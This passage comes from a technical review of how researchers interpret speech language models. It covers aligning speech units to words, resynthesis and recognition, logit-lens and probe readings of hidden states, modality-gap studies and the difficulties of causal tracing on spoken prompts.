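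The error can be large. Spirit LM's training data averages about 17.5 merged units per second, and at that rate positions 15 to 28 correspond to roughly 0.86 to 1.66 seconds. A researcher who used those times to locate the name above would miss almost half of it and include half a second of the audio that follows.

After repeated units are merged, they can still be mapped back to words if their durations are kept. In Sicherman and Adi's example, 12 12 25 31 31 31 becomes 12 25 31 with durations of 2, 1 and 3. Adding up the durations shows that unit 31 covers frames 3 to 5, counting from 0. A word that covers frames 2 to 4 therefore corresponds to units 25 and 31, at positions 1 and 2 of the merged sequence. But unit 31 continues into the next word, so the merged sequence can't be split exactly at the word boundary.

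Modica and colleagues' published formulas assume a constant rate and don't include durations. If their program gave Spirit LM merged units, as in the model's training, the formulas alone would select the wrong positions. Their code may have corrected for this in a step that the paper doesn't describe. Inspecting the audio segments would not reveal the error, because the times would be right even though the positions were wrong. A simple check is to compare the number of tokens with the recording's length in seconds multiplied by 25.

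A correct alignment shows which tokens cover the part of the recording where the speaker says a name such as "France", but not whether those tokens identify the name. The aligner uses only the audio and the transcript, so the alignment would be the same even if the tokeniser had assigned "France" units that better fit another word.

### Turning units back into audio and transcribing it

Resynthesis tests whether the units themselves contain the words. A synthesiser turns the units into audio, a speech recogniser transcribes it, and the researcher compares the result with what the speaker said. Lakhotia and colleagues preferred a recogniser that outputs phones without help from a language model, which would favour familiar words and likely sentences. They also tried a recogniser with a language model, and asked people to transcribe the speech. These are some of the error rates for audiobook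 recordings:

| Input to the synthesiser | Phones, no language model | Characters, with language model | Characters, human listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 7.9% | 5.1% | 10.7% |
| 200 HuBERT units | 11.1% | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| 50 HuBERT units | 16.7% | 11.9% | 13.1% |
| 200 spectrogram units | 45.2% | 46.1% | 62.6% |

With 200 HuBERT units, the phone error rate is 3.1 percentage points higher than for speech made from the original text. The gap almost disappears in the character error rate of the recogniser with a language model, probably because the language model corrects many of the errors, although phone and character error rates aren't directly comparable. People also correct errors this way, and as Lakhotia and colleagues point out, they can't stop using their knowledge of words.

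The synthesiser may also make up for faults in the units. With 200 HuBERT units, the phone error rate was 8.9% for the reader whose voice the synthesiser had learned and 11.1% for the audiobook recordings. The encoder had been trained on the same kind of audiobooks, so it should have produced better units for those recordings. Lakhotia and colleagues suggest that the synthesiser had learned to compensate for the poorer units in the reader's speech. Easier sentences don't explain the difference, because speech synthesised from the original text had almost the same error rate for both sets of recordings. But the other measures showed this effect only for the weakest units.

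The synthesiser and recogniser can supply only so much. They could not make up for the poor units in the last row of the table, which came from clustering an ordinary spectrogram. Sicherman and Adi's lookup table removes the trained synthesiser. With 200 HuBERT units and a piece of audio for each combination of neighbours, the recogniser got 4.7% of characters wrong, compared with 4.1% when a neural decoder produced the audio. Only 1.5% of the pieces were missing from the table and had to come from the recording itself, so most of the words must come from the units or from the recogniser's knowledge of English, not from the synthesiser.

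A recogniser with a low average error rate can still get particular names wrong. Modica and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe their synthetic prompts without first converting the audio to units, and it got 19% of the words wrong, which they attribute to the difficulty of proper nouns. If a recogniser gets a name wrong after resynthesis, the researcher therefore needs to know whether it also gets that name wrong in the original recording.

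### Training a model to translate units into text

A recogniser can also take the units directly, without synthesised audio. It learns from transcribed recordings that a tokeniser has converted into units. A typical system, described in *On-device Streaming Discrete Speech Units* (2025), takes units from the 21st layer of WavLM, processes the sequence with a 12-layer network, and generates the text with a 6-layer network.

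Recent error rates are low enough to be useful but not negligible. In *PhonoVoxtLM* (2026), a language model for text and speech transcribed audiobooks encoded with a vocabulary of 1,000 HuBERT units. It got 7.1% of words wrong on clean recordings and 17.8% on harder ones. With the paper's "phonological" tokens, the error rates fell to 4.2% and 8.6%. Those tokens use a codebook of 2,000 entries, but they also did better than 2,000 HuBERT units, so the larger codebook doesn't explain the improvement.

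Even a 7.1% word error rate is a problem for someone who wants to know which words a particular question contained. If errors were independent, the chance of transcribing an eight-word question correctly would be $0.929^8$, or about 55%.

Using units instead of continuous vectors can reduce recognition accuracy by less than it first appears. *Comparing Unsupervised and Supervised Semantic Speech Tokens* (2025) tested recognisers on MyST, a collection of children's speech. The word error rate was 11.9% with 2,000 WavLM units and 10.1% with continuous vectors. But the continuous vectors came from a version of WavLM fine-tuned on MyST transcripts. With units from that version, the error rate was 10.7%, so most of the difference came from the fine-tuning rather than the clustering.

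*Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features* found that continuous features were better for recognising words, but discrete tokens were better for recognising phonemes, where their lowest error rate was 7.0%. The paper suggests that tokens are closer to the phoneme structure of speech, which makes the mapping from tokens to phonemes easier to learn.

A low error rate shows that the unit sequence, together with what the translator learned in training, is enough to identify most of the words. A high error rate may only mean that the translator is weak or that the speech is unlike its training data. As with resynthesis, part of a correct transcript can come from the translator's knowledge of the language. The recogniser for children's speech reduces this risk by choosing the most likely letter at each frame, without a separate network that generates the sentence, but it can still learn common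 letter patterns from its training transcripts.

Some improvements to unit recognition make it less suitable for interpretation. *Frontend Token Enhancement for Token-Based Speech Recognition* (2026) improves the tokens of noisy speech before recognition, and with this step, tokens gave better results than continuous vectors. *Leveraging Soft Distributions of SSL-Derived Discrete Speech Tokens for Downstream Inference* (2026) replaces the single nearest unit with a distribution over units, which preserves the difference between a frame near the centre of a cluster and one near its edge. Both methods give the recogniser input that an ordinary speech language model doesn't receive. To find out what was in the language model's input, a researcher has to translate the exact string of units it received, including any errors.

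### Recognition without paired transcripts

Most languages don't have enough transcribed speech to train such a translator. Unsupervised speech recognition uses recordings and unrelated text in the same language, with no information about which words belong to which recording. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Speech Recognition at the Syllable Level*, compare it to deciphering an unknown script. The aim is to find a mapping $y^*$ from speech to text that gives the transcripts the same statistics as real text. If $p_X$ is the distribution of speech and $p_Y$ the distribution of text, then for every possible text $y$,

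$$p_Y(y) = \int_{x:\, y^*(x)=y} p_X(x)\, dx.$$

In other words, the total probability of all the recordings that map to a sentence should equal the probability of that sentence in text.

Suppose a language has three phonemes, a, b and c, which make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the text. If clusters 9, 4 and 2 make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the speech, the obvious guess is that they stand for a, b and c. If b and c were equally common, their frequencies wouldn't distinguish them, but their order could, for example if b often came before a and c rarely did. If swapping b and c left all the statistics unchanged, no method that relies on matching statistics could tell them apart. Yang, Barkoczi and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence-Level Unsupervised Training in Speech Recognition*, give two conditions under which learning from unpaired data is possible and derive a bound on the resulting error.

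Real speech is harder because a phoneme covers a variable number of frames. *Analyzing the Robustness of Unsupervised Speech Recognition* (2021) describes an early system that clustered speech into discrete tokens and learned a matrix that maps tokens to phonemes. This matrix is close to a lookup table, but people had to mark the phoneme boundaries first.

wav2vec-U, introduced in *Unsupervised Speech Recognition* (2021), finds its own segments. According to *Towards End-to-end Unsupervised Speech Recognition* (2022), it runs k-means on wav2vec 2.0 vectors, reduces their dimensionality, and averages neighbouring vectors in the same cluster. It then averages adjacent pairs of segments to make the sequence about as long as a phoneme sequence. The cluster numbers only determine where to merge, and the recogniser takes the averaged vectors as input.

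The recogniser is a small network called the generator, $G$, which turns the segments $X$ into phonemes. A second network, the discriminator $C$, learns to distinguish the generator's output from real text $Y$ that a program has converted to phonemes. In its basic form, this adversarial training is

$$\min_G \max_C \; \mathbb{E}[\log C(Y)] + \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - C(G(X)))],$$

where $C$ gives the probability that a sequence comes from real text. The discriminator adjusts to raise this value and the generator to lower it, so the generator's output becomes more like real phoneme sequences. *Pushing the Limits of Unsupervised Unit Discovery for SSL Speech Representation* (2023) lists further terms that encourage smooth output and a variety of phonemes.

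On TIMIT, wav2vec-U had a phoneme error rate of 11.3%, compared with 26.1% for the best earlier unsupervised system. Its successor, wav2vec-U 2.0, simplifies how the speech is prepared and also trains the generator to predict labels computed from the waveform. Another successor, REBORN, uses reinforcement learning to improve the segments. Wang and colleagues list error rates on clean audiobooks of 13.3% for wav2vec-U, 12.2% for wav2vec-U 2.0 and 8.3% for REBORN.

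All three results depend on a program that converts spelling into phonemes, which many languages lack. Without one, the results are much worse. Wang and colleagues' own system, SylCipher, avoids phonemes by dividing speech into syllable-like segments and text into written syllables. One shared network learns to fill in missing syllables in both, and a final stage matches speech to text by how often syllables occur in each position and near each other. The table gives the percentage of characters each system got wrong on audiobooks. In the matched condition, the text is the recordings' transcripts, no longer paired with the audio.

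| System | Text units | Matched text | Unmatched text |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec-U | Letters | 35.6% | 43.3% |
| REBORN | Letters | 37.8% | 76.6% |
| SylCipher | Syllables | 21.8% | 35.9% |
| SylCipher with self-training | Syllables | 17.5% | 33.3% |

Even after self-training, which fine-tunes another recogniser on the system's own transcripts, a third of the characters are wrong when the text comes from elsewhere. The type of text matters a great deal. For a related syllable system, Wang and colleagues found that the error rate rose from 33.0% to 39.4% when they replaced half of the text with news, and to 75.6% when they used image captions.

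Decipherment works without transcripts that match sounds to symbols, so its success is stronger evidence than a supervised translator's that patterns in the speech match patterns in the language. It is less reliable for interpreting a single sentence, because the training rewards output that resembles real text and a wrong transcript can look plausible. Systems such as wav2vec-U also transcribe the audio from continuous vectors, so to translate Spirit LM's input, a researcher would have to train a similar system on Spirit LM's units.

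### Whose mistake is it?

Suppose a speaker asks for the capital of Niger, and the language model answers "Abuja", the capital of Nigeria. A translator trained on units outputs "Nigeria" for the name in the question. The tokeniser might have lost the difference between the names, so that the model answered the question it received. Or the translator may have output "Nigeria" because that name was more common in its training data. Resynthesis followed by recognition could give the same wrong name for the same reason, so agreement between the two methods isn't independent confirmation. Alignment can't show which explanation is right, because it starts from a transcript that already contains "Niger".

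The researcher can learn more by testing the translator on many recordings of both names, including some by the same speaker. If the translator usually distinguishes "Niger" from "Nigeria" but fails on this recording, the units are a plausible cause. If it outputs "Nigeria" for almost every recording of "Niger", its transcript gives no evidence of why the language model answered "Abuja".

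## Can words be read from the model's hidden states?

A translator trained on units is separate from the language model, so it can suggest which words the units contain but not how the language model represented them. If a model answers "Abuja" to a question about Niger, it would help to know whether its hidden states represented the name as "Niger" or "Nigeria". A hidden state is a long list of unlabelled numbers, but an interleaved model's vocabulary contains text tokens as well as units, so researchers can try to express its hidden states in words.

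### The logit lens

A language model converts its last hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same calculation to earlier layers. If $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state for position $i$ after layer $\ell$, the probability of token $x$ is

$$p^{(\ell)}(x \mid i) = \text{softmax}\big(W_{\text{out}}\,\text{Norm}(h_i^{(\ell)})\big)_x .$$

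Norm rescales the vector, as the model does before its final step. The matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ has one row per token, so multiplying the rescaled vector by it gives each token a score, called a logit. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

For example, suppose the rescaled hidden state is (2, 1) and the vocabulary has only four tokens.

| Token | Row of $W_{\text{out}}$ | Score | Probability |
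|---|---|---|---|
| "line" | (1.2, 0.4) | 2.8 | 55% |
| "lime" | (1.0, 0.5) | 2.5 | 41% |
| unit 71 | (0.5, −1.0) | 0.0 | 3% |
| unit 12 | (−1.0, 1.0) | −1.0 | 1% |

The logit lens returns "line" for this hidden state because the model's unembedding matrix has rows for text tokens. Without those rows, the lens would give unit 71 a probability of 73%. A speech-only model might represent the word just as well, but it has no text rows, so the logit lens can only return unit numbers.

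The model applies this calculation only to the last hidden state, so it isn't guaranteed to make sense for earlier ones. It often works because each layer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it, and the token with the highest final score tends to score well some layers earlier. If a word doesn't appear in the logit lens output, the hidden state may still contain it in another form.

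### Three ways to look for a spoken word

Sternberg and colleagues looked for words in the SIMS models and in variants they trained. Their main model was the SIMS model based on Llama 3.2, which has 3 billion parameters and uses 500 HuBERT-style units. They wrote 282 short prompts that each have one correct completion, such as "The capital of France is" or "The opposite of hot is", and had a synthetic voice read them. They also used 2,100 natural utterances, 300 from each of seven collections of recordings.

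They added two methods that don't depend on the model's output step. The latent lens compares a speech hidden state with the model's hidden states for written words. For each word in a list, it averages the hidden states at each layer over many occurrences of the word in ordinary text. It then ranks the words by the cosine similarity between these averages and the speech hidden state.

The other method is a linear probe, a single layer trained to predict the word from the hidden state. Sternberg and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer of the language model on 5 million speech-token positions with known words, and left the language model unchanged. Each probe can predict any of the 10,000 most frequent text tokens or any of the words in the test.

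They looked for the word being spoken and the one after it. The table shows, for the main model, how often the correct word was among the top ten candidates.

| Method | Spoken word, prompts | Spoken word, natural speech | Next word, prompts | Next word, natural speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 61.9% | 71.7% | 23.9% | 27.1% |
| Latent lens | 68.1% | 40.3% | 41.2% | 20.0% |
| Linear probe | 87.7% | 89.4% | 30.6% | 57.4% |

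All three methods often find the spoken word, although nobody trained the model to transcribe. Sternberg and colleagues call this "implicit latent transcription". The logit lens results are the most surprising, because that method learns nothing from paired speech and text. A probe learns from millions of labelled examples, so it can find a word that the model represents in a form unlike text. In a model based on Qwen2.5, for instance, the probe found 87.1% of the words in the prompts and the logit lens found 32.9%.

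The figures for natural speech average over very different collections. The latent lens found 24.5% of the spoken words in recordings of Wikipedia articles and 76.3% in VCTK, a collection of short sentences read aloud. The probes had an advantage on one of the seven collections, People's Speech, because they were trained on it. They found the next word 70.9% of the time there, and 39.4% to 57.6% of the time in the other six.

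### What counts as finding a word

A word counts as found if it appears among the top $k$ candidates for any of its speech tokens at any layer. If $S(w)$ is the set of positions that belong to word $w$, $y_w$ is its text token and $D$ is the set of test words, the score is

$$\text{Recall@}k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{w \in D}\mathbb{1}\big[\,y_w \in \text{Top}_k(p_i^{(\ell)}) \text{ for some } i \in S(w) \text{ and some } \ell\,\big].$$

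(For words that take several text tokens, only the first is tested.)

This gives each word many chances to count as found. A typical word covers six speech tokens, and the model has 28 layers, which makes 168 hidden states. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of a hit, 57% of words would count as found. Real hits aren't independent, but the calculation shows why a high score doesn't mean that a word can be read from most of its hidden states.

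Sternberg and colleagues checked this by choosing 20 other words of similar frequency for each spoken word and counting hits for them in the same way. These control words scored 14.8% on the prompts and 6.3% on natural speech with the latent lens, and 9.3% and 8.2% with the probes. Since the control words had as many chances to score a hit, neither generous counting nor a preference for common words can explain the main result.

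The control can't rule out that the model guessed the word from context. After "the capital of the United", for example, "Kingdom" is a good guess before anyone says it, unlike a random word of the same frequency. Restricting the logit lens to particular positions helps to test whether the model is guessing.

| Positions counted for the spoken word | Recall@10 |
|---|---|
| Any | 61.7% |
| Final quarter | 38.6% |
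| Final token only | 33.9% |
| First token only | 9.2% |

Context probably doesn't explain most of the hits. If it did, many words would be readable at their first token, but most become readable only later, as more of the sound arrives. Poorly timed word boundaries could also lower the score for the first token. The logit lens also finds words in recordings of a single word, where there is no context.

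When a word is readable at a given layer, it is usually readable at only one or two of its positions, and only 37.7% of the words found stay readable for five or more consecutive layers. Counting only the top candidate lowers the main model's score from 61.9% to 37.2%. Reading a single hidden state in the middle of a word will therefore probably yield nothing useful.

Sternberg and colleagues also added up the probabilities that the logit lens gives to all text tokens and to all units. Units get most of the probability in the first two layers, text does from there to layer 25, and units do again in the last three. They conclude that the model works in text between reading units and predicting them. But Llama 3.2 has about 128,000 text tokens and only 500 units, so a hidden state that favoured no token would give text more than 99% of the probability. They repeated the test with only the 200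 highest-scoring tokens, but this has the same problem, because a random ranking would put fewer than one unit among them on average. The recovery of specific words is much better evidence that the model works in text than this shift in probability.

### Which models transcribe

To find out what causes implicit transcription, Sternberg and colleagues trained versions of the Llama model that differed in their starting point and training data. The table gives the logit lens scores for the spoken word in the prompts, counting the top ten candidates.

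| Starting point | Training data | Words found |
|---|---|---|
| Text model | One-third interleaved | 48.8% |
| Text model | Two-thirds interleaved | 49.1% |
| Text model | Five-sixths interleaved | 2.7% |
| Text model | Speech and text, never interleaved | 3.8% |
| Text model | Speech only | 0.2% |
| Random weights | One-third interleaved | 2.2% |
| Random weights | Speech and text, never interleaved | 5.8% |

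Neither a trained text model nor interleaved data is enough on its own. This makes sense because a text model already has a representation of "France", and interleaving puts the spoken word in the same contexts as the written one.

The collapse with five-sixths interleaving is harder to explain. Sternberg and colleagues suggest that too much interleaved data leaves too little pure speech and pure text, but they didn't test this. The result comes from one model, and training runs can differ considerably. The official SIMS model, built with the same recipe as their one-third version, scored 13 points higher. The comparison also uses only the logit lens. The probe found much in the Qwen2.5 model that the logit lens missed, so the five-sixths model may still represent the words in a form that its output step doesn't decode.

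### Partial words, wrong words and answers

A spoken word often becomes readable in stages. As the model processes "teacher", the logit lens first returns "tea", then "teach" and finally "teacher". Similarly, "white" begins as "why", and "Pakistan" begins as "pack". These early readings fit the sounds so far, so a wrong word at one position doesn't mean that the model misrecognized the spoken word.

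Sometimes the decoded word stays wrong. For a recording of "lime", the logit lens returns "lie" and then settles on "line". "Lime" and "line" differ only in their final consonants, which are both nasal. The logit lens can't show whether the error arose in the tokeniser or the language model.

Hidden states can also contain words that nobody has said. For example, the logit lens returns "London" during the prompt "The capital of the United Kingdom is". At the last word of a prompt, the correct answer was among the main model's top ten candidates 41.6% of the time.

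The abstract of the paper's first version described two stages, in which the model transcribes a word and then predicts the next one in text. In the revised paper, Sternberg and colleagues report no consistent order across the prompts and suggest that the two stages may overlap. So a plot in which "Kingdom" appears a few layers before "London" does not reliably show how the model generally works.

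They also compared transcription with factual knowledge. A model got a prompt right if it gave a true spoken statement, such as "The color of a banana is yellow", a higher probability than a false one that ended in "red". Across models, the rank correlation with accuracy on this test was 0.70 for the share of spoken words found and 0.65 for the share of next words found. Judging from the reported significance levels, there were only about 14 models. Many were variants of one another, and starting from a good text model probably improves both transcription and knowledge. These correlations therefore don't show that better transcription leads to more correct answers.

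Sternberg and colleagues make clear that a model doesn't necessarily use a word that can be decoded from its hidden states. A probe might find "lime" in a vector even if no later layer uses that part of it. Agreement between the three methods makes it more likely that the word is represented, but doesn't show that the model uses it.

### Is the readable text enough to answer the question?

Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, tested whether speech models work mainly from an internal transcript by comparing them with a cascade, in which a speech recogniser passes a transcript to a text model. The speech models receive continuous audio features and answer in text. A model that works mainly from an internal transcript should give the same answers as the cascade, including the same wrong ones. Earlier comparisons often used a different text model in the cascade, so disagreements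 could come from the text models instead of the treatment of audio. Billa therefore gave each cascade the same text model that the speech model was built on.

Billa measures agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often two systems agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Two systems that are both accurate agree often simply because they are both right. With four equally common answers, two systems that are each right 87% of the time and make independent errors have a kappa of about 0.68.

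Agreement between Ultravox, a speech model built on Llama 3.1, and its matched cascade, measured by kappa, was 0.93 for sorting news stories into four topics, 0.78 for common-sense questions and 0.75 for sentiment. When both got a topic wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. For Qwen2-Audio, a model from Alibaba, kappa on these tasks ranged from 0.54 to 0.85.

Billa argues that when a transcript contains all the information needed for a task, any model that recovers the transcript must make the same predictions. This doesn't follow, since two systems with the same information can use it differently, and speech training may have changed how the text model reasons. Qwen2-Audio seems to be an example. The tests also show similar behaviour only for clean audio. In loud background chatter, the cascades lost much less accuracy than the speech models on sentiment and common-sense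 questions.

The logit lens recovered some text from both models. In Ultravox's last tested layer, 34% of the tokens the lens returned for the audio positions appeared somewhere in the transcript. For a recording that mentioned the "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", it returned "the House of Commons in July". The highest share for Qwen2-Audio was 23%.

Billa then treated the text from Ultravox as a transcript and gave it to a separate copy of Llama 3.1. The table shows how well the copy did.

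| Task | Agreement with Ultravox (kappa) | Accuracy from decoded text | Ultravox's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 0.94 | 88.1% | 86.7% |
| Sentiment | 0.14 | 51.3% | 84.2% |
| Common sense | 0.25 | 33.1% | 66.9% |

A few words such as "football" or "stocks" are enough to identify a news topic. But the decoded text was almost useless for judging sentiment, where guessing would score 50% and Ultravox got 84.2% right. Ultravox must have used information that the logit lens didn't return, such as a "not". An explanation of Ultravox's answer based on the decoded text would therefore leave out much of the information the model had.

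Two methods of reading text from Qwen2-Audio's hidden states also give opposite results. A probe trained to read letters recovered about half of the characters at the input to the language model but only 29% by the last layer, so text seems to fade. Between the same points, the share of the logit lens's tokens that appeared in the transcript rose from almost none to 22%, so text seems to emerge.

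Billa also removed the directions that predict text from the hidden states, and the accuracy of both models fell to almost zero. This is more direct evidence that the models use those directions than any decoding method provides.

### When the audio arrives as continuous features

Models fed continuous features usually have an adapter, a small network that converts an audio encoder's vectors into vectors the language model can take as input. Ògúnrèmí, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate*, found the nearest text token to each of these vectors. If $q$ is an adapter vector, $E_j$ is the input vector for text token $j$ and $m$ is the average of all the token vectors, the nearest token is

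$$\arg\max_j \cos(q - m,\; E_j - m).$$

In tests on speech in 12 languages with SALMONN, Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal, most of the tokens nearest to the hidden states were English, whatever the speaker's language, although Qwen2-Audio also had many Chinese ones. In SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio, the tokens often gave the meaning of a foreign word. For the French "il est mort à Osaka mardi" ("he died in Osaka on Tuesday"), they included "him", "died" and "Sunday". In Phi-4-Multimodal, the tokens more often spelled out the sound. For the Italian "desiderio", they included "desider", "tidal", "ir" and "ial".

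Ògúnrèmí and colleagues suggest the difference comes from the encoders. SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio use Whisper, which learned both to transcribe speech and to translate it into English, while Phi-4-Multimodal's encoder learned only to transcribe. This is plausible, but the three models differ in many other ways.

The method could account for at most about half of the words, and some of those matches are weak because a word counts as spelled out if the tokens contain at least half of its phones in the right order. By this rule, the tokens "laptop" and "anticip" count as spelling out the Yorùbá word "láti".

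The same approach would reveal less about a model built on units. An adapter's output can change with the context, but a unit has the same input vector wherever it occurs. The nearest text token to unit 71 would therefore always be the same, even though unit 71 occurs in many words. Information that depends on context can only be read from later layers.

Researchers can also use the logit lens to look for properties other than words. In *AudioLens*, Yang, Ho and colleagues (2025) used it to study how three models recognise a speaker's gender, language and emotion, and the animal that made a sound. They gave each model a recording and the start of an answer, such as "The speaker's gender is", and tested at each layer whether the correct label scored higher than the alternatives. This is much easier than finding a word among more than 100,000 tokens, because there are only two to nine labels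 to compare.

The correct label generally scored higher in deeper layers when a model's final answer was right, but when the answer was wrong, it often scored highest in a middle layer and then fell. Yang and colleagues sorted the recordings by the answer at the last layer, so the two groups had to differ there. The peak in the middle is more informative because it suggests that some models reached the right answer but didn't keep it. These readings come from the last word of the written prompt, just before the model answers, so they don't show whether the hidden states for the audio itself contain a readable label.

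### Speech and text that point the same way

If a model represents spoken and written words alike, their hidden states should become similar even when the logit lens returns nothing readable. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (*Understanding the Modality Gap*, 2025) tested this in speech models they built from four text models, using Whisper's encoder and an adapter. They gave each model the same questions as speech and as text, then compared the average hidden states at every layer.

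Whether speech and text converge with depth depends on the measure. In deeper layers, their vectors pointed in more similar directions but were further apart. For example, suppose the speech and text vectors are (2, 1) and (1, 2) at an early layer, and (10, 8) and (5, 5) at a later one. The cosine similarity rises from 0.80 to 0.99, but the distance rises from 1.4 to 5.8 because the vectors have become longer and differ in length.

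Averages over a whole question could be similar even if individual words were not, so Xiang and colleagues also matched each text token to the most similar speech position. The matches mostly followed the order of the words, although nobody had trained the models to align them. Their alignment score averages the similarity of the best matches over all $L$ layers and $T$ text tokens:

$$\frac{1}{LT}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\max_i \cos\big(h^{\text{speech}}_{\ell,i},\, h^{\text{text}}_{\ell,j}\big).$$

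They compared this score with the modality gap, the difference between a model's performance on written and spoken versions of the same questions. Among models trained with LoRA, which keeps the text model's weights fixed and trains small additions to them, the score accounted for 81% of the variation in the gap. The relationship was much weaker when all the weights were trained. The data points are checkpoints saved at different times during the same training runs. Training tends to increase similarity and reduce the gap, so the two could be correlated even if neither affected the other.

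In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), a different group from the HuBERT researchers, tested whether similar hidden states lead to similar answers. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the relationships within two sets of vectors. The CKA score rises if the hidden states for "Paris" and "Rome" are close to each other in both text and speech, even if the speech vectors lie far from the text vectors.

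In two of the four models Hsu and colleagues studied, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, speech and text had high CKA in the middle layers. They then used a version of the logit lens to measure the correct answer's lead over the closest alternative at each layer. On 1,000 reasoning questions, Qwen2.5-Omni answered 233 correctly only from text and 107 correctly only from speech. In both groups, the correct answer's lead in the last six layers was larger for the version of the question that the model answered correctly.

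Some of this late difference is inevitable, because Hsu and colleagues grouped the questions by whether the final answers were right. But the middle layers could have differed too, and speech and text looked alike in those layers. Similar geometry therefore isn't enough to conclude that a model will treat a spoken question like a written one. Weak alignment also doesn't guarantee a large gap between speech and text scores. Qwen2-Audio had no clear band of high CKA, and it scored 43 points lower for speech on a test of general knowledge but only 2 points lower on the reasoning questions.

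### Why models answer worse from speech

A model might do worse on spoken questions because speech training damaged its general abilities. To separate this effect from the modality gap, Xiang and colleagues tested their models on written questions before and after speech training. They measured the total drop from the original text model's score on written questions to the speech model's score on spoken ones. About a third of this drop was already present when the speech model was given written questions, and the rest appeared only with spoken questions.

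Misrecognized words explain some of that remainder. One of Xiang and colleagues' models mistook "Brittany" for "Britain" and answered the wrong question. In other cases, the model identified the topic correctly but got a fact wrong that it got right when the question was given as text.

Hsu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Omni's direct answers with those it gave from a speech recogniser's transcript.

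| Input | Reasoning questions | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Written question | 72.7% | 73.5% |
| Recogniser's transcript | 67.4% | 59.2% |
| Speech | 59.9% | 70.2% |

On the reasoning questions, giving the model a transcript recovered more than half of the loss, so the model evidently had trouble with speech that a recogniser could transcribe. On general knowledge, the model did worse with the transcript than with the speech. A transcript can also lose the formatting of multiple-choice options, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of misheard words.

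Most of the gap in reasoning between text and speech came from one type of puzzle, in which the model has to work out who is telling the truth from a chain of statements. The model scored 89.6% on these puzzles from text and 52.0% from speech. On navigation puzzles, it scored 58.0% from both. Keeping track of several linked statements may therefore be particularly hard in speech, whereas isolated recognition errors would probably affect more types of question.

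The length of the speech sequence is another possible cause. In late layers of Qwen2.5-Omni, the model typically spread 90% of its attention over almost four times as many tokens for speech as for text. Hsu and colleagues sped up the recordings of 178 reasoning questions by 20%, choosing questions that the model had answered correctly from text but not from speech. The model then answered 61 of them correctly, including 50 of the 123 that a speech recogniser had transcribed correctly. Removing silences fixed 68 answers, and merging neighbouring speech tokens inside the model fixed 26.

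These repairs also made some right answers wrong. Speeding up the recordings therefore raised overall accuracy by only 2.2 points. Under different instructions, merging tokens fixed many more answers but lowered overall accuracy by 1.5 points. Repeating every word of the written questions also lowered accuracy, which suggests that a longer, redundant sequence can cause errors even when the model has every word. But doubled words are unusual in text, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the errors instead.

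Models built on units could have the same problem, since units also greatly outnumber text tokens. Sternberg and colleagues list sequence length, transcription errors and the computation used for transcription as possible reasons for the gap in interleaved models, but they didn't test any of them.

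## Can a model's answer be traced to particular speech tokens?

Researchers have to change something inside a model and observe the result to find out whether the model uses the words that a lens or probe finds in its hidden states. One method, causal tracing, damages the model's representation of a word, restores one piece of it, and measures how far the correct answer recovers. Meng and colleagues used it in 2022 to study how text models recall facts, and Modica and colleagues adapted it to speech.

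The method compares three runs of the same model. In the clean run, the model gets an intact prompt, such as "The capital of Italy is", and the program stores every hidden state. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the input vectors for "Italy", which obscures the country the prompt names. The restored run has the same noise, but the program replaces one hidden state, such as the one for "Italy" after layer 10, with its stored value from the clean run, and the later layers continue from there.

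If $o$ is the correct answer, the total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of the restored state are

$$\text{TE} = P_{\text{clean}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o), \qquad \text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o).$$

Suppose "Rome" has a probability of 0.60 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.45 in the restored run. The total effect is 0.50 and the indirect effect is 0.35, so restoring this one hidden state recovers 70% of the probability lost to the noise. Repeating this for every layer and position and averaging over many prompts shows where restoration helps most.

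In text models, two areas of the map stand out. One is the last token of the subject, particularly in the feed-forward networks of the middle layers, which process each position separately. The other is the last token of the prompt in the upper layers, just before the model produces the answer.

### "Italy" and "Switzerland" don't line up

Causal tracing relies on two properties of text. The researcher can see which tokens hold the subject, and she can often find a second prompt that matches the first position by position. For example, she can run the model on the corrupted prompt "The capital of Switzerland is", replace the hidden state for "Switzerland" with the one for "Italy" from "The capital of Italy is", and see whether the answer changes from "Bern" to "Rome". The other words line up if each country's name takes one token.

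Spoken names rarely match like this. Suppose a tokeniser produces 25 tokens per second and doesn't merge repeats, and the speaker takes 0.80 seconds for "The capital of", 0.40 for "Italy", 0.64 for "Switzerland" and 0.20 for "is".

| Words | Positions with "Italy" | Positions with "Switzerland" |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of" | 0–19 | 0–19 |
| Country | 20–29 | 20–35 |
| "is" | 30–34 | 36–40 |

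Position 32 belongs to "is" in one recording and to the end of "Switzerland" in the other. Copying the state at that position from the first run into the second would put part of "is" inside the country's name. Even positions that fall within both names don't correspond, since position 25 is halfway through "Italy" but less than a third of the way through "Switzerland". Merging repeated units would change all these positions again.

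Researchers can get around the mismatch in several ways, and each has a cost.

| Repair | Cost |
|---|---|
| Add noise to the name's own tokens | The noisy vectors match no real unit, and the result can depend on the strength of the noise |
| Replace the name with silence before tokenising | Units outside the name may change, and merging may shrink the silence to a few tokens |
| Speed up or slow down one name | A change of speed alters many units by itself |
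| Use only names with equal token counts | This discards many pairs, and the sounds inside the names still don't line up |
| Stretch one name's hidden states to fit the other | Some states appear twice or not at all |
| Average each name's hidden states into one vector | The order of the sounds disappears, and the model never computed this vector itself |
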